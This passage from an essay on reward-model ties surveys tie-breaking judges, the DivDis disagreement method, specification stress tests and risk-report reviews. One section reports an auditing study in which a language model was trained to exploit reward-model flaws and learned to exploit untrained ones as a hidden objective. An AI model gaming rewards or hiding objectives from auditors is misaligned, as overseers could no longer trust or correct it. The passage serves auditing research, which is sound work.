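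A tie can still help to decide which cases need a closer look. *SESSE* (2026) tests a judge that breaks each comparison into separate votes and reports a tie when the votes are equal. With Gemini Flash Lite, an ordinary one-step judgement was right on 88.0% of examples where the votes favoured one answer, but on only 67.9% of those where they tied. Only 2.6% of the 1,000 examples tied, so the second figure is uncertain by about nine points. Ties were much more worth reviewing than other examples, but sending all 26 to people would have caught only about 8 of roughly 125 errors. With a weaker model, 21.3% of examples tied, but the ordinary judgement was almost as accurate on them (66.7%) as on the rest (69.8%), so reviewing the ties would have been little better than reviewing examples at random.

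### Training predictors to disagree, then asking for labels

Comparing the outputs a policy produces can miss solutions that it seldom finds. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, search for such solutions directly. In their example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that recognises the animal is tied with one that recognises the background.

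Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output heads. All the heads must fit the labelled training pictures. On unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, a penalty makes the heads' answers as independent of each other as possible. It uses the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

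Here p(a, b) is the share of new pictures that get answer a from one head and b from the other. Suppose cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand are equally common among the new pictures. If both heads use the background, I is log 2, or about 0.69. If one uses the background and the other the animal, I is 0. I is also 0.69 if one head always contradicts the other, so the penalty also discourages heads that disagree only by reversing each other's answers.

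People then label a few of the pictures the heads disagree on most, and the developer keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the two rules.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

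| Method, each with two models or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels alone did not help the ensemble, because both members had learned much the same rule. DivDis normally used 16 labels, but with only four it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On the Camelyon17 tissue images it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. On one collection of celebrity portraits, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, while an older method tuned with extra labels identifying the groups reached 81.1%.

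The method needs unlabelled data from the new conditions. This is a much weaker requirement than labelled data, but someone still has to know which conditions to collect data from. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the robust model without further assumptions. They also object that methods of this type learn only two models, while a dataset may contain many usable cues. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads at once, but only on a toy problem with two input features.

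Their experiments cover classifiers, but a developer could try the same idea on a reward model by training several heads that agree on the recorded comparisons and disagree about new outputs, then asking people about those outputs. For the calendar program, the unlabelled data would be a list of future years.

### Stress tests of written specifications

Developers increasingly train models on a specification, a document of principles and rules for the model's behaviour, and use other models to judge whether answers comply. A compliance check is a coarse reward, so very different answers can receive the same verdict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

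They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict, which produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting claiming that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, each of which involved two values. For each value, a language model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for) and placed every answer on it. The researchers measured disagreement as the larger of the two standard deviations of these scores. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which guarantees that at least two answers lie three or more points apart. Among about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced marked divergence across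 most of the models.

Three judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Each column below comes from a sample of 1,000 scenarios.

| Majority verdict | Random scenarios | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the second row. If five quite different answers all fail, the specification may contradict itself and leave no acceptable answer. In a finer comparison, all five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

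The 17.9% in the first row is more relevant to ties. In these scenarios the models behave very differently, yet every answer passes. If the sample is representative, about 4,700 of the 26,295 scenarios in that group are like this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification is too coarse to distinguish the better answers from the worse ones in these scenarios. Training a model only on the verdict would not favor any of these answers over the others.

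Disagreement among the judges makes these figures less reliable. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they read the same principle differently. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Stress tests of this type are good at finding tied answers that differ, but people still have to decide which answer the specification should prefer.

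### Does looking inside a model help?

Two policies that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside, so internal evidence could in principle distinguish them. The most relevant experiment is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They taught a language model about a set of flaws in reward models, such as supposedly scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned more generally to produce whatever reward models were said to score highly, so it also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

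Four teams who didn't know about this objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. Those three used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, searched the training data, and wrote prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team had access only to the model's answers, not its weights or training data.

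This is encouraging evidence that access matters, but the successful teams had several sources of evidence, so the contest does not show how much examining the model's internals helped. The researchers had also planted a single, wide-ranging objective. A policy that submits patch B may instead have only a habit of listing special cases, which a search for hidden goals could easily miss.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be the only basis for an audit. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account of how a network works, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Methods that translate internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based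 on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. In a tie audit, they are best used to suggest which conditions to test. If a reference to the list of test years appeared in the translation while the model was writing patch B, the auditor would know to try other years.

### Limits of current assessments

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in developers' own risk assessments. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in October 2026. It thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models lacked the capabilities to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training.

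METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review covers far more than reward ties, but it is relevant to them because many different policies can produce good behaviour in tests. Limited capability reduces the damage a model could do, but it doesn't show which of those policies the developer has, and it will offer less reassurance as models improve.

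### Objections to tie audits

The change in conditions that matters may be one that nobody foresees, and no audit fully solves this problem. Auditors can narrow it by collecting unlabelled inputs from the intended setting, trying extreme and boundary values, and reusing conditions that caused past failures. Finding tied options that diverge also has some value even if the auditor cannot predict when the divergence will matter, because a developer could keep both patches, run them side by side and raise an alarm when they disagree. The alarm would go off in February 2028 even if nobody had thought of that year beforehand. However, it would not go off if both patches were wrong in the same way, and running two versions of a large model is expensive.

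There are also far too many near-ties to read. A thousand prompts with 16 outputs each make 120,000 pairs, and at the rate in the calendar example, 72,000 of them would be tied. Grouping outputs by behaviour removes most of this work. If each prompt has two groups of passing outputs, only 1,000 differences are left to examine. Reviewers can start with the pairs where the policy most strongly prefers one output, since the rewards for the two are nearly equal. Moya and colleagues rank ties for training in a similar way. For pairs that seem identical, a random sample is enough to roughly limit the failure rate. Finding no failures in 300 independent pairs would put it below about 1%. This approach is convincing for code but weaker for open-ended writing, where grouping is unreliable.

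Reward models may make the same errors, as members of an ensemble often do, so their agreement can be weak evidence. A common base model is one source of shared errors. Malik and colleagues compared reward models on eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that each reward model tended to rank the output of its own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. Auditors should therefore mix model families and, where possible, include a check that does not depend on a language model's judgment, such as running the code.

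Training that improves a judge in some areas can make it worse in others. The training method in *VERA*, which had no dedicated safety objective, raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's scores on five of the six parts of RewardBench 2, but its accuracy on the sixth, safety, fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. An auditor who looked only at the five improved scores would have chosen a judge that was much worse at recognising unsafe answers.

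Finally, many ties are correct, and an audit that treats every tie as suspicious will waste effort and may do harm. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 tied pairs hide an important difference, and that the audit flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 585 pairs, of which only 90 hide an important difference. Reviewers who see five or six false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully or feel obliged to pick a winner each time. If their choices feed back into training, the reward model learns arbitrary preferences between good answers.

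Reviewers need a way to record ties. Pairs that remain equal when conditions change can then be used for tie training.
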